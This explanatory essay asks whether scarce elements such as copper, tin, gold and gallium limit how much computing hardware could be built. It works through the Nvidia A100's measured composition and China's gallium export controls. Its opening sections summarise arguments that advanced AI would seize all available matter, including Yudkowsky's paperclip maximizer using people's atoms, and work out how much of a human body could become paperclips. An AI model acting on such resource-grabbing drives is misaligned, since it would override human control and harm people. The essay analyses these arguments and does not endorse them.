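# Scarce elements as a limit on turning matter into computers

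## When an element, and not total mass, is the limit

Computers depend on particular chemical elements. Chipmakers form transistors in silicon, wire them together with copper, and add small amounts of elements such as hafnium and tungsten where silicon and copper would work poorly. Some of these elements are rare in the Earth's crust, while others are common in rock but refined in only a few countries. A shortage of any one of them could limit computing capacity (compute) by limiting how much hardware can be built. This matters for advanced AI because the people who make a well-known family of arguments expect AI systems to seek ever more resources, including hardware, and often write as if any kind of matter could be turned into computers.

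*The basic AI drives*, by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently unless something counteracts the tendency. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) wrote that such systems would aim to make "every joule of energy, every atom" count. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), argued more generally that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, which summarises both writers, lists matter and free energy among the resources that could serve almost any goal, for instance as extra hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, put it more bluntly, writing that a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make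 paperclips, does not hate anybody, but "you're made out of atoms that it can use to make paperclips". The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reprinted this argument in order to answer it.

Taken literally, these statements treat all matter as interchangeable. The writers probably did not mean that, since an argument about motives only needs some of the matter to be useful. But the literal reading is misleading for estimating how much hardware an AI could build, because chemical processes cannot turn one element into another. Nuclear reactions can, but nobody supplies industry with copper or gallium that way. A builder who needs gallium cannot get it from pure quartz, however much is available, because quartz contains only silicon and oxygen.

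### One recipe and its supplies

Suppose that each unit of some hardware design needs fixed amounts of several elements. Call that list, with the amounts, the design's recipe. Then:

units built = the minimum, over all elements in the recipe, of (supply ÷ amount per unit)

An imaginary processor needs 200 grams of copper and a hundredth of a gram of gallium. A builder with two tonnes of copper and 50 grams of gallium has enough copper for 10,000 processors but only enough gallium for 5,000, so a tonne of copper is left over. Gallium is the binding constraint, the input that limits output, even though each processor contains 20,000 times as much copper.

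The US Geological Survey's *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025) uses a similar assumption to estimate the damage from a cut in imports. It multiplies each industry's output by a fixed ratio of mineral use and requires the sum to equal the quantity still available. Fixed ratios are reasonable for the single year it models, because factories can't redesign much in that time, but the ratios can change over a longer period.

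The formula also leaves open what counts as supply. It gives a rate of building if supply means a year's production, and a total if supply means the material in the ground. There are several ways to count that material. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material in or on the crust that people could feasibly extract at a profit now or potentially later. Resources can include deposits that geologists only infer. Reserves are the much smaller part that people could extract economically at the time of the estimate, whether or not a mine exists there yet.

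Reserves are therefore a poor upper limit on supply. They grow when prices rise, geologists find new deposits or engineers find cheaper methods, and they can shrink for the opposite reasons. The figures are also rough, because USGS compiles them from governments, company reports and journal articles rather than measuring reserves itself. Some national estimates have gone unchanged for years because nobody supplied new information. Production can also far exceed old expectations. Lithium output rose from 6,100 tons in 1994, excluding the United States, to about 290,000 tons worldwide in 2025.

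Crustal abundance, the widest measure, is an element's average share of the crust by mass, usually given in parts per million (ppm). One ppm equals one gram per tonne of rock. The crust weighs more than 10 billion billion tonnes, so even an element at one ppm adds up to over ten trillion tonnes. Nearly all of that is spread thinly through ordinary rock, which USGS does not count as a resource because extracting a gram from a tonne costs more than most metals are worth. Crustal abundance includes this material regardless of extraction cost, which may or may not matter to a builder with far better machinery.

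Companies recover some metals almost only as by-products, as with gallium from bauxite, the ore of aluminium. The National Research Council's *Minerals, Critical Minerals, and the U.S. Economy* (2008) warns that the market for the main product largely determines how much of such a metal is available. If the gallium price doubles, refiners have a reason to capture more of the gallium already passing through their plants, but little reason to process more bauxite, since aluminium pays for the operation. So a higher price can raise supply readily up to a point, then hardly at all until it becomes worthwhile to produce the metal for its own sake.

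### Why critical does not mean rare

Governments and companies that worry about "critical minerals" list them by importance and supply risk, not by rarity. The National Research Council's report, from a committee that first met in December 2006, calls a mineral critical if it performs an essential function for which few or no satisfactory substitutes exist, and if its supply has a high probability of being restricted. The committee charted minerals on these two axes and treated criticality as a matter of degree. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Mineral Resources* (2026) still starts from this definition.

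Neither axis measures abundance, so a common element can rate as more critical than a rare one. Of 11 minerals or mineral groups, the committee rated five as critical or nearly so: the platinum-group metals, the rare earths, indium, manganese and niobium. It placed tantalum outside the critical zone, although manganese, at about 0.1% of the crust, is hundreds of times as common. It also placed copper outside the zone because it thought the supply was safe, even though the economy could not do without copper.

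Researchers at Yale later extended the chart to three axes. In *On the materials basis of modern society*, Graedel, Harper and colleagues (2013) describe these as supply risk, vulnerability to supply restriction and environmental implications, and score six elements that commonly occur in copper ores. Gold makes up only a few parts per billion of the crust, but its supply risk was much lower than that of arsenic, which is hundreds of times as common. Gold scored high on the other two axes, partly because silver, its most viable substitute, is less available. The environmental axis reflects what a society cares about. An AI system that did not care about pollution could ignore that axis, but an interruption of supply would still stop its factories.

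The US Energy Act of 2020 follows the same logic. As quoted by USGS, it defines a mineral as critical if it is essential to the economy or national security, has a supply chain vulnerable to disruption, and serves an essential function in manufacturing. The Act's examples of disruption include foreign political risk, military conflict and abrupt growth in demand. To apply the definition, USGS economists ran more than 1,200 scenarios for 84 mineral commodities. In each scenario, one country cut off its exports for a year. The economists recommended listing a mineral if the expected loss to US gross domestic product was more than $2 million a year, or if the mineral had only one domestic producer.

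The November 2025 list has 60 entries. It includes aluminium and silicon, even though silicon makes up more than a quarter of the crust by mass, but it does not include gold. Copper is also on the list, although it was considered essential but not critical in 2008 and its crustal abundance has not changed since. The economists recommended dropping arsenic and tellurium, but the final version kept both, so the list is not purely the output of a model.

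These lists help identify supply chains that could break soon, but they are weaker evidence of a lasting physical limit. A shortage caused by one country's export rules might end with new refineries elsewhere, and the National Research Council's committee thought that availability over periods longer than about ten years depends largely on investment. So for an AI-run industry, the first question is how fast it could build mines and refineries, and the second is how many atoms of the element exist.

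### From a stockpile to a body of rock

Arguments about matter in bulk usually start with a whole planet or asteroid and not with separate piles of metal. The recipe formula carries over if shares of mass replace quantities. Let the product contain a given share of each element and let the rock contain some other share. Then:

convertible fraction = the minimum, over all elements in the product, of (share in the rock ÷ share in the product)

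The convertible fraction is the largest share of the rock's mass that can become the product before one element runs out. It assumes perfect extraction, so any real process would convert less. It cannot exceed one, and it equals one only if the rock and product have exactly the same composition.

How much of a human body could be turned into Yudkowsky's paperclips depends on what the paperclips are made of. An ordinary steel paperclip weighs about a gram and is nearly all iron. A 70-kilogram adult contains about four grams of iron, enough for about four paperclips, so the convertible fraction is around 0.006 per cent. The rest of the body, mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, is no use for steel. If the paperclips can be plastic, far more of the body is usable. Polyethylene is about 86 per cent carbon and 14 per cent hydrogen, and a body is roughly 18 per cent carbon and 10 per cent hydrogen.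 Carbon therefore runs out first, at a convertible fraction of about 21 per cent, which is enough for more than 14,000 one-gram paperclips.

The fraction of rock that can be converted depends on the element's share of the rock relative to its share of the product, not on its rarity alone. If an element makes up one ppm of the rock and one per cent of the product, at most one part in 10,000 of the rock can be converted. If the product needs only 0.1 ppm of the element, the rock contains ten times the share required, so the element cannot be the limit.

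### What substitution changes

Substitution means replacing an element with another element, material or design that does the same job. The plastic paperclip is an extreme case because its recipe contains no iron and uses something the body has plenty of. More often a substitute has some drawback, and a toy example shows the effect.

A builder has 100 units of element X and 1,000 units of element Y. Recipe A makes a processor from one unit of X and one of Y. With recipe A alone, the builder makes 100 processors, runs out of X and has 900 units of Y left over. Recipe B makes an equally good processor from three units of Y and no X. With recipe B, the builder can turn the 900 leftover units into 300 more processors, for a total of 400.

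That is a large gain, but the supply of X still limits output. With one more unit of X, the builder could make one more processor by recipe A. That processor also needs a unit of Y, which has to be taken from recipe B, reducing B's output by a third of a processor. The net gain is two-thirds of a processor. Before the substitute existed, an extra unit of X added a whole processor and an extra unit of Y added nothing. Now Y is also a limit, and an extra unit of it adds a third of a processor.

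| Recipes available | Processors built | Gain from one more X | Gain from one more Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 X + 1 Y) | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B (3 Y) | 400 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A and C (1 Y) | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| A with 0.05 X instead of 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

With unlimited X, the builder could have made 1,000 processors by recipe A. Scarcity of X reduces that to 100 with recipe A alone, and to 400 when recipe B is also available. Recipe B also lets the builder make processors without X, so if the supply of X disappeared, output would fall from 400 to 333 rather than to zero.

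The gains from one more unit also show where a capable planner would put its effort. Omohundro expects AI systems to follow a "resource balance principle", shifting resources between their parts until the last bit given to each contributes the same amount. In the toy economy with only recipe A, such a system would put no effort into mining more Y. It would look for X or for a way to do without it, moving effort toward whichever helped more. When one element is short, the principle therefore gives atoms very unequal values, even though Omohundro also writes of making every atom count.

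It is also generous to assume that Recipe B's processors are as good as the originals. If each Recipe B processor did only half the work, the 400 processors would be worth 250 of the old kind, and one more unit of X would gain five-sixths of a processor instead of two-thirds. Real substitutes can also run out alongside X, in which case switching to them gains very little. Graedel and colleagues point out that the best replacement for a rare earth or a platinum-group metal is generally another metal from the same group, with the same supply risk.

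Two kinds of recipe would remove the limit altogether. One kind contains no X and performs well enough, which in the toy economy means giving at least as much compute per unit of Y as recipe A does. Recipe C in the table meets this standard because it uses only one unit of Y. Recipe B would meet it only if each of its processors did the work of three. Designs for computers built mostly from carbon are attempts at this kind of recipe. They would rely on molecular manufacturing, a proposed method of production in which machines place molecules with atomic precision.

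The other kind still uses X, but so little that something else runs out first. At 0.05 units per processor, 100 units of X are enough for 2,000 processors, but the builder runs out of Y after 1,000. Unlike recipe C's, this removal is conditional, because X becomes scarce again if the builder later finds more than 2,000 units of Y.

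## What an AI accelerator is made of

Chipmakers keep most details of their AI hardware secret, so the most reliable way to learn what it contains is to take a finished product apart. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) reports the measured composition of the Nvidia A100, an accelerator (a processor module built for AI workloads) released in 2020. Nvidia's later modules have largely replaced the A100 in sales, but OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, and comparable measurements of newer accelerators are scarce.

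### The measured recipe

Cloud companies supplied broken modules for the study. The researchers separated the heatsink (the metal block that carries heat away), the printed circuit board, the package that holds the processor and memory chips, and a set of small current regulators. A laboratory heated the pieces to 500°C to drive off the plastic and ground the rest to grains no bigger than 0.2 millimetres. It then dissolved 1.2-gram samples in three different acid mixtures, because no single mixture suits every element. The last step was optical emission spectroscopy. Each element gives off light at its own wavelengths in a hot plasma, and the brightness of that light shows how much of the element the sample contains.

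The laboratory found 32 elements, with a combined mass of about 1,497 grams. Copper accounts for 1,374 grams, or 92 per cent. Iron comes next at 45.5 grams, then tin at 20.3, silicon at 13.4 and nickel at 11.1. The other 27 elements together weigh about 33 grams, including half a gram of silver and 0.04 grams of gold.

Most of this metal does no computing. The heatsink weighs about 1,325 grams and contains about 1,300 grams of copper, 95 per cent of the copper in the module. The circuit board adds roughly 148 grams, mainly copper and iron, and the regulators add 11. The package containing the processor and its memory weighs 13 grams, less than one per cent of the module's weight.

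The paper's text disagrees with its table in two places, and the table looks right both times. The text gives the beryllium content as 0.0000238 grams and lists beryllium as the least abundant element. The table gives 0.0238 grams, a thousand times as much, which matches the sum of the amounts in the four components. That makes cadmium the least abundant, at 0.0044 grams. The text also gives the regulators' magnesium content as 6.6 per cent, but in the table that figure is for manganese.

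The table oddly lists 5.25 grams of chromium in the chip package but only 0.08 grams of copper, although such packages contain many layers of copper wiring. If the copper figure is a few grams too low, the module's total hardly changes, because most of it is in the heatsink. The table also leaves out oxygen, the carbon that burned off with the plastic, and any metal lost in mining, refining and manufacturing, so a builder would need somewhat more of each element than the finished module contains.

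### What a chemical analysis can miss

The table doesn't list gallium, germanium, hafnium or indium, four metals that often come up in discussions of chip supply. Gallium's absence is some evidence that the accelerator contains little or none, because the laboratory chose its third acid mixture partly to detect gallium and tantalum. Some manufacturers put a sheet of indium between the processor and its heatsink. The sheet could weigh around a gram, too much for the laboratory to overlook, so indium's absence suggests that this accelerator doesn't have one.

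Chipmakers deposit some materials, including hafnium oxide, in films only a few nanometres thick, which the analysis could miss. The A100's package contains 1,353 square millimetres of silicon. A two-nanometre film over that whole area, with ten times the density of water, would weigh about 27 micrograms. Grinding would mix it into 13 grams of other material, so a 1.2-gram sample of the powder would contain about 2.5 micrograms of it, or two parts per million. The smallest quantity in the table's chip column is 22 micrograms of calcium, which shines very brightly in a plasma. An element that shines less brightly or dissolves poorly could easily go unnoticed at 2.5 micrograms.

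The analysis probably missed tungsten. *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory* (2023) describes X-ray measurements of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside the processor in modules like the A100. The researchers estimated that a stack contains about 1.5 per cent tungsten. They did not trust the exact figure, because X-rays from deeper layers weaken on the way out, but the measurement does indicate that the metal is present. Tungsten tends to form an insoluble solid in nitric acid, and the A100 laboratory spun solids out of its solutions before measuring them, so the tungsten may have been removed with the residue.

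Making a module uses up materials that an analysis of the finished product cannot detect. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) report in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the first stage of chipmaking alone takes more than 1,000 steps and about 300 chemicals. A single large factory can use 38 million litres of ultrapure water a day. Fluorinated gases etch the circuits, and USGS describes hydrofluoric acid, made from the mineral fluorspar, as essential for cleaning and etching. Helium cools wafers during processing, and neon is the main gas in many of the lasers that print circuit patterns.

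The recipe should count these inputs by how much a factory loses per module, which can be much less than the amount that flows through its machines. A factory that captured and reused nearly all its helium would need little new helium even if it made far more chips. Neon is hard to exhaust because air contains about 18 parts per million of it by volume, and gas companies can extract more from the air.

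Such inputs can still stop production in the short run. In its 2026 outlook for critical minerals, the International Energy Agency (IEA) lists helium and sulphur among the markets hurt by the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Refiners turn sulphur into the sulphuric acid they need to process copper and nickel. China restricted its exports of the acid in May 2026 after sulphur supplies fell. Neither helium nor sulphur is among the 32 elements in the A100.

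### How many A100s the world's metal could make

The table below applies the recipe formula to five metals, one at a time, assuming that nobody else uses any of them.

The output and reserve figures come mainly from chapters of the 2026 USGS summaries. Mines produced 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, and reserves are 980 million tonnes (Flanagan, 2026, *Copper*). For tin, output is 290,000 tonnes and reserves are just over 6 million (Friedline, 2026, *Tin*). For nickel, output is 3.9 million tonnes and reserves are at least 140 million (Stewart, 2026, *Nickel*). For silver, output is 26,000 tonnes and reserves are 610,000 (Hartingh, 2026, *Silver*). For gold, output is 3,300 tonnes (USGS, 2026, *Gold*) and reserves are 66,000, according to tas's *Mineral Basic Statistics*, an online compilation of USGS data.

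The last column assumes a crust of 25 billion billion tonnes and round textbook values for crustal abundance. Published abundances differ by a factor of two or more for several of these metals, so small differences in that column mean little.

| Metal | Grams per A100 | A100s from 2025 mine output | A100s from reserves | Crustal abundance (ppm) | A100s from the whole crust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
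| Copper | 1,374 | 17 billion | 710 billion | 60 | 1.1 billion billion |
| Tin | 20.3 | 14 billion | 300 billion | 2.3 | 2.8 billion billion |
| Nickel | 11.1 | 350 billion | 13,000 billion | 84 | 190 billion billion |
| Silver | 0.553 | 47 billion | 1,100 billion | 0.075 | 3.4 billion billion |
| Gold | 0.0426 | 77 billion | 1,500 billion | 0.004 | 2.3 billion billion |

Of these five metals, tin would run out first if the modules were built from a year's mine output or from reserves, although each module contains almost 70 times as much copper as tin. Copper would run out first only if the metals came from the whole crust.

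Counting resources instead of reserves raises the totals. Flanagan reports 1.5 billion tonnes of copper in identified resources and an estimated 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones, together enough for about 3,600 billion A100s. Stewart reports 350 million tonnes of nickel resources, enough for more than 30,000 billion A100s. Friedline describes tin resources as extensive but gives no total. Mine output understates yearly supply, because refiners also recover metal from scrap. Silver supply is harder to expand than its row suggests, because most silver is mined as a by-product of lead, zinc, copper and gold.

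In the crust column, all the metals except nickel are within a factor of about three of each other. This is probably partly because rare metals tend to be expensive, so engineers use them sparingly, and a module contains very little gold and a lot of copper. Because the values are so close, a builder who found a substitute for copper would soon run short of gold, tin or silver.

The full recipe contains tighter limits than the table shows. An A100 contains 0.2 grams of palladium, and the compilation by tas puts world palladium output at 190 tonnes in 2025. That is enough for only 950 million modules, about a fifteenth of the number that tin allows. Three-quarters of the palladium in an A100 is on the circuit board. Electronics makers have already replaced palladium with nickel in many capacitors, so this limit may be fairly easy to relax.

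Other elements on the list are probably impurities. For example, the module contains 23 milligrams of thallium, mostly in the heatsink, where it has no obvious purpose. World production of thallium is tiny, so treating it as a requirement would give a very low and almost certainly false limit. Only an engineer who knows the design can tell all the impurities from the ingredients.

### From the crust to modules

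Copper makes up 92 per cent of the module and about 60 parts per million of the crust. At most about 65 grams of each tonne of average rock (60 ÷ 920,000) could therefore become A100s, leaving more than 99.99 per cent of the rock unused. One module would use up the copper in about 23 tonnes of rock.

Even 65 grams per tonne may be too high, because the amount of bismuth in the crust is uncertain. The module contains 2.8 grams of bismuth, and published estimates of its crustal abundance range from under 0.01 to nearly 0.2 parts per million. Copper would still run out first at the high end of that range, but at the low end bismuth would run out first and cut the yield to about 5 grams per tonne.

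An aluminium heatsink would save copper but perform worse. *Heat Sink Performance Analysis through Numerical Technique* (2010) rates copper as roughly twice as efficient, although heavier and more expensive. If Nvidia replaced the 1,300 grams of copper with an aluminium block of the same size, weighing about 390 grams, and changed nothing else, each module would need only 75 grams of copper. The crust contains enough copper for about 20 billion billion such modules, but enough gold for only 2.3 billion billion. Gold would become the limiting metal among the five, so the number of modules would roughly double instead of rising eighteenfold.

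The convertible fraction falls from 65 to about 55 grams per tonne even though the number of modules doubles, because each module now weighs about 590 grams instead of 1,500. Maximising the convertible fraction would favour the heavy copper heatsink and yield half as many processors. When the product's design can change, the number of modules per tonne of rock is a better guide than the share of the rock that becomes product.

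The gain would be larger if an aluminium heatsink also needed none of the other metals in the original. The original heatsink contained more than two-thirds of the module's gold and almost half its tin, perhaps as plating, solder or contamination. Without those metals in the heatsink, tin would be the next of the five to limit production, at nearly five times the original number of modules.

Replacing only the copper in the heatsink with aluminium would not increase the number of accelerators that could be built from a year's mine output, because tin and palladium would run out before copper. Poorer cooling might also force the processor to run more slowly, unless the heatsink were enlarged. A larger heatsink would take up more space but would hardly strain the supply of aluminium, which makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust.

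### Servers, buildings and the share of world demand

An A100 needs a server with ordinary processors, memory and storage, and the server needs a rack, power and cooling. Schön and colleagues cite estimates that a standard 15.8-kilogram server contains 1,420 grams of aluminium, 1,000 of copper, 60 of tin, 10 of tungsten, 1.2 of gold and 0.3 of tantalum. The server contains less copper than one A100 but 28 times as much gold.

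If eight accelerators share such a server, the gold needed per accelerator rises from 0.04 to 0.19 grams. The whole crust then has enough gold for about half a billion billion accelerators, half as many as its copper allows. Including the server therefore makes gold the limiting element instead of copper, even with the copper heatsink counted. The estimate is rough because AI servers differ from standard ones. Schön and colleagues expect them to need more copper, aluminium and rare earths for heavier power connections, the metal plates and heat exchangers used in liquid cooling, and the magnets in fans and pumps.

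Sales figures give a sense of how much metal the industry uses now. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) draws on sales data from the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia sold about 200,000 AI cards in the first quarter of 2022 and more than a million in the last quarter of 2024. It sold more than a million in every quarter of 2025, or at least four million that year.

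Four million cards with the composition of an A100 would contain about 5,500 tonnes of copper, or 0.02 per cent of the year's mine output. The share would be about 0.03 per cent for tin, less than 0.01 per cent for silver, gold and nickel, and 0.4 per cent for palladium. Including the standard servers would raise gold's share to 0.02 per cent and change copper's very little.

Buildings, cables, transformers and cooling systems add much more copper. But even if they used a hundred times as much as the cards, the total would be about 2.4 per cent of mine output. This estimate covers only one year's new Nvidia hardware. It leaves out other companies' accelerators and data centres that do no AI work, so the share for all data centres is higher. A metal with a small market could be under more strain than copper, since a few tonnes matter when the world produces only a few hundred. The IEA names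 semiconductors, robotics and AI as reasons to pay more attention to gallium, germanium, indium and antimony.

It is harder to say whether each new card needs more metal than the last. Morand and colleagues modelled 174 Nvidia workstation cards from 2013 to 2024. The estimated carbon footprint of making one card rose from around 50 to around 200 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, but metal depletion, a measure that gives rarer metals more weight, stayed almost flat.

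The flat line is weak evidence about the cards, however, because the model assigns every card the same value for the heatsink, circuit board and casing, adapted from the A100, and those parts account for nearly all the depletion. A separate study for the French environment agency ADEME, which Morand and colleagues use as a check, varied these parts. Its estimates for six cards differ by a factor of more than two. The lowest is for the L4, a small card from 2023, so newer cards do not always need more.

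The amount of metal needed for a given amount of compute also depends on how long the hardware lasts and how much of its peak speed it delivers. Falk and colleagues estimated how many A100 modules the training of GPT-4 would wear out, relying on outside guesses about the model's design because OpenAI has not disclosed it. If the modules last one year and deliver 20 per cent of their peak speed on useful work, training would wear out 8,800 of them, containing about 12 tonnes of copper. If they last five years and deliver 60 per cent, it would wear out 587, containing about 0.8 tonnes.

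That fifteenfold saving needs no new material or change to the recipe. The calculation also treats a worn-out module as waste, although it still contains 1,374 grams of copper. An operator who melted down old heatsinks to make new ones would need fresh copper mainly to expand.

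## Gallium: common in rock, refined almost only in China

A data centre needs some gallium, because many newer power supplies contain gallium nitride switches and short optical links often rely on gallium arsenide lasers. The laboratory that took the A100 apart looked for gallium but listed none. Gallium makes up about 19 parts per million of the Earth's crust, slightly more than lead, but Chinese plants produced 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium in 2025.

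### What gallium does in a data centre

A data centre receives alternating current at high voltage, while a processor runs on direct current at about one volt. The power supplies in between chop the current into pulses, often more than 100,000 times a second, and smooth the pulses into a steady lower voltage. The switches that chop the current must block hundreds of volts when off and conduct with very little resistance when on.

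How well a switch can do both depends on its material's band gap, the energy an electron needs to break free of the bonds between atoms and carry current. The gap is about 1.1 electronvolts in silicon and 3.4 in gallium nitride. When a switch is off, the voltage across it accelerates stray electrons. If they gain enough energy, they knock others loose, and the switch stops blocking current. A wide band gap makes electrons harder to knock loose, so gallium nitride can withstand an electric field about ten times as strong as silicon can.

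The layer that blocks the voltage can then be a tenth as thick. It can also have about a hundred times the density of charge carriers, because the density it tolerates grows with the square of the field. Together, these changes cut resistance to roughly a thousandth for the same area in an ideal, simple switch where current flows straight through the chip. Commercial gallium nitride transistors have a different layout and gain much less, but enough to make the chip smaller and waste less energy as heat.

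A smaller chip also has less charge to move each time it switches, so it can switch more often for the same loss. Faster switching helps shrink the rest of the power supply. A 5-kilowatt supply handles 50 millijoules per cycle when it switches 100,000 times a second, but only 5 millijoules at a million times a second, so it can use smaller coils and capacitors.

Electrons move through gallium arsenide about six times as easily as through silicon, which makes it suitable for high-frequency radio chips in phones, radar and satellites. Unlike silicon, it also turns current into light efficiently. According to Compound Semiconductor's *The quiet war beneath our electronic chips* (2026), Chinese controls on gallium and related metals affect products including the optical links in AI data centres.

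Accelerators need very little gallium. Suppose the power supplies for one accelerator contain a square centimetre of gallium nitride switches, with a gallium nitride layer five micrometres thick. That layer contains about 2.6 milligrams of gallium. Twenty laser chips, each a quarter of a millimetre across and cut from an ordinary gallium arsenide wafer, add about 2 milligrams. Even if factories wasted 99 per cent of the gallium they bought, an accelerator would need about half a gram. At that rate, four million accelerators, roughly what Nvidia sold in 2025, would need about two tonnes.

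### From bauxite to metal

Gallium rarely forms ores of its own. Its ions have the same charge as aluminium's and are nearly the same size, so they replace aluminium in minerals and are spread thinly through them. *Gallium*, Schnebele's chapter in the 2026 USGS summaries, gives the average gallium content of bauxite as 50 parts per million. That is less than three times the crustal average, which is very low for an ore.

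Refineries that turn bauxite into alumina (aluminium oxide) concentrate the gallium further without intending to. The Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* (2026) describes how it builds up in the refinery's liquid, and a patent abstract, the European Patent Office's *Process for extracting and purifying gallium from Bayer liquors* (1989), sets out one way to remove it. The whole sequence runs roughly as follows:

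1. The refinery crushes bauxite and heats it in caustic soda. The aluminium dissolves, along with about 70 per cent of the gallium. The rest leaves with the solid waste.
2. The refinery cools the liquid, known as Bayer liquor, and adds seed crystals. Aluminium hydroxide crystallises, while most of the gallium stays dissolved.
3. The liquor goes back to dissolve more bauxite. Every round brings in more gallium, so the concentration climbs until losses match what comes in.
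4. Part of the liquor flows through a column of resin that binds gallium. Acid then washes the gallium off the resin, and the liquor returns to the refinery.
5. The operator purifies and concentrates the gallium solution, then runs an electric current through it to deposit the metal.

Chipmakers need purer metal than most gallium plants produce, so another company usually refines it again. One firm in New York does this with imported metal and with scrap from wafer factories.

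*A Review of the Current State of Research on Gallium Recovery* reports that extraction with resin has become the main method because it is simple, recovers much of the gallium and causes little contamination. Sources disagree more about how many refineries could start extracting now. The Payne Institute gives typical liquor concentrations of 30 to 80 parts per million (ppm) and thinks extraction is profitable above about 80 to 100 ppm. By those figures most refineries fall short, although long-running circuits can reach 200 or 300 ppm. AlCircle's *Gallium faces growing pressure as aluminium production shifts to recycling* says recycling the liquor normally produces concentrations of 100 to 300 ppm, which would put nearly all refineries above the threshold.

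### What a higher price can and can't do

The Payne Institute estimates how much gallium a refinery could produce by assuming that each tonne of alumina takes 2.5 tonnes of bauxite and that the plant recovers 30 per cent of the gallium that dissolves. On these assumptions, the bauxite for a tonne of alumina contains 125 grams of gallium, of which the plant recovers about 26. That gallium is worth $15 at the average US import price for 2025, $580 per kilogram, while the tonne of alumina sells for a few hundred dollars. The gallium is worth far too little to justify opening a bauxite mine, but it may well justify adding a resin plant to an existing refinery.

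By October 2026 the gallium price had reached $3,350 per kilogram, according to Euro2day's *Metlen* (2026). At that price, the same 26 grams are worth about $88, enough to matter to a refinery's owners. Even so, gallium would have to cost around $13,000 per kilogram to earn as much as alumina at $350 a tonne. Frenzel's *An abundance of key elements* describes this as the point where mines start to produce a by-product for its own sake. The price seems unlikely to stay that high, because existing refineries could add so much supply first.

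Miners dig up roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year. At 50 parts per million, that ore contains about 22,500 tonnes of gallium, which the table compares with Schnebele's production figures.

| World gallium, 2025 | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Contained in the bauxite mined | about 22,500 |
| Recoverable at the Payne Institute's rates | about 4,700 |
| Capacity of existing gallium plants | 1,700 |
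| Actual output | 900 |

About 96 per cent of the gallium in mined bauxite therefore goes unrecovered. The 4,700-tonne figure may be too low. The Greek company Metlen plans to extract 50 tonnes a year from a refinery producing 1.265 million tonnes of alumina, but the Payne Institute's formula gives only 33 tonnes for a refinery of that size.

More careful estimates also put potential supply well above current output. Frenzel warns against multiplying a total tonnage by an average concentration, since concentrations vary between mines and only the richer ones are worth extracting from. He instead ran thousands of simulations over the likely range of ore compositions, which gave a supply potential of 2,900 to 10,400 tonnes a year with 95 per cent probability, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Gallium and germanium production could be seven times higher*. World output has about doubled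 since then and is still less than a third of the lower figure. Frenzel, Ketris and colleagues (2016) concluded in *On the current and future availability of gallium* that the main limit is the amount of installed plant, and that production would not reach even the minimum potential before 2050.

Refiners leave so much gallium behind partly because the market is so small that one big plant can flood it and push the price too low to justify building the plant. According to the Payne Institute, China got round this by requiring its growing aluminium industry to install gallium extraction, and output rose from 22 tonnes in 2005 to 444 in 2015. That is a doubling about every 2.3 years. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan shut down as cheap Chinese metal reached the market.

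AlCircle raises a different worry, that more aluminium recycling could reduce the supply of gallium because recycled aluminium needs no bauxite. But 96 per cent of the gallium is still unrecovered, so even if bauxite mining halved, the ore mined would still contain more than ten times as much gallium as the world now produces. Schnebele estimates that all known bauxite resources contain more than a million tonnes of gallium. With the Payne Institute's recovery rate, a million tonnes would sustain 2025 output for about 230 years.

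### China's export controls and the price gap

Geology does not explain why buyers outside China have struggled to get gallium. The Chinese government has restricted exports of several metals used in computing hardware, and the table lists the main steps. The dates come from Schnebele, the IEA's 2026 outlook and Compound Semiconductor, except for two later additions. SMM's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026) reports the July 2026 measure. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports the latest extension, and The Northern Miner's *China extends reprieve for U.S. mineral buyers* (2026) gives the same end date. "Dual-use" goods have both civilian and military uses.

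| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Exporters of gallium and germanium need licences |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, and on any dual-use exports to the US military |
| February 2025 | Licences for indium, tungsten and some other metals |
| April 2025 | Controls on seven heavy rare earths |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth rules, reaching products made abroad; soon suspended for a year |
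| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the December 2024 ban on sales to the US; the military ban stays |
| July 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports to 14 European organisations, some of them in compound semiconductors |
| 24 November 2026 | Suspension of the ban on sales to the US extended to 27 January 2027 |

The suspensions have left the licensing system in place, and the government could let the ban resume at the end of January. But the ban did less damage than its wording suggests. Schnebele estimates that US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11 to 25 tonnes, even though the ban was in force until November. Reported US consumption barely changed, at 19 tonnes. The average import price rose by about 30 per cent. Countries other than China had supplied most US imports even before the ban, and presumably some of them resold Chinese metal or drew on stocks.

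The price gap between regions is clearer evidence of a barrier. The IEA found that gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China in early 2026. The gap was similar for two heavy rare earths and nearly threefold for germanium. Freight can't explain the difference, since flying a kilogram of metal from China to Europe costs a few dollars. If the world were running out of gallium, the price would be high in China too. Chinese gallium plants also had about 700 tonnes of unused capacity in 2025.

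The higher price is trivial for a data centre, but a supplier running out of gallium would hurt it. Half a gram of gallium costs less than two dollars even at $3,350 per kilogram, while an accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars.

### New plants outside China

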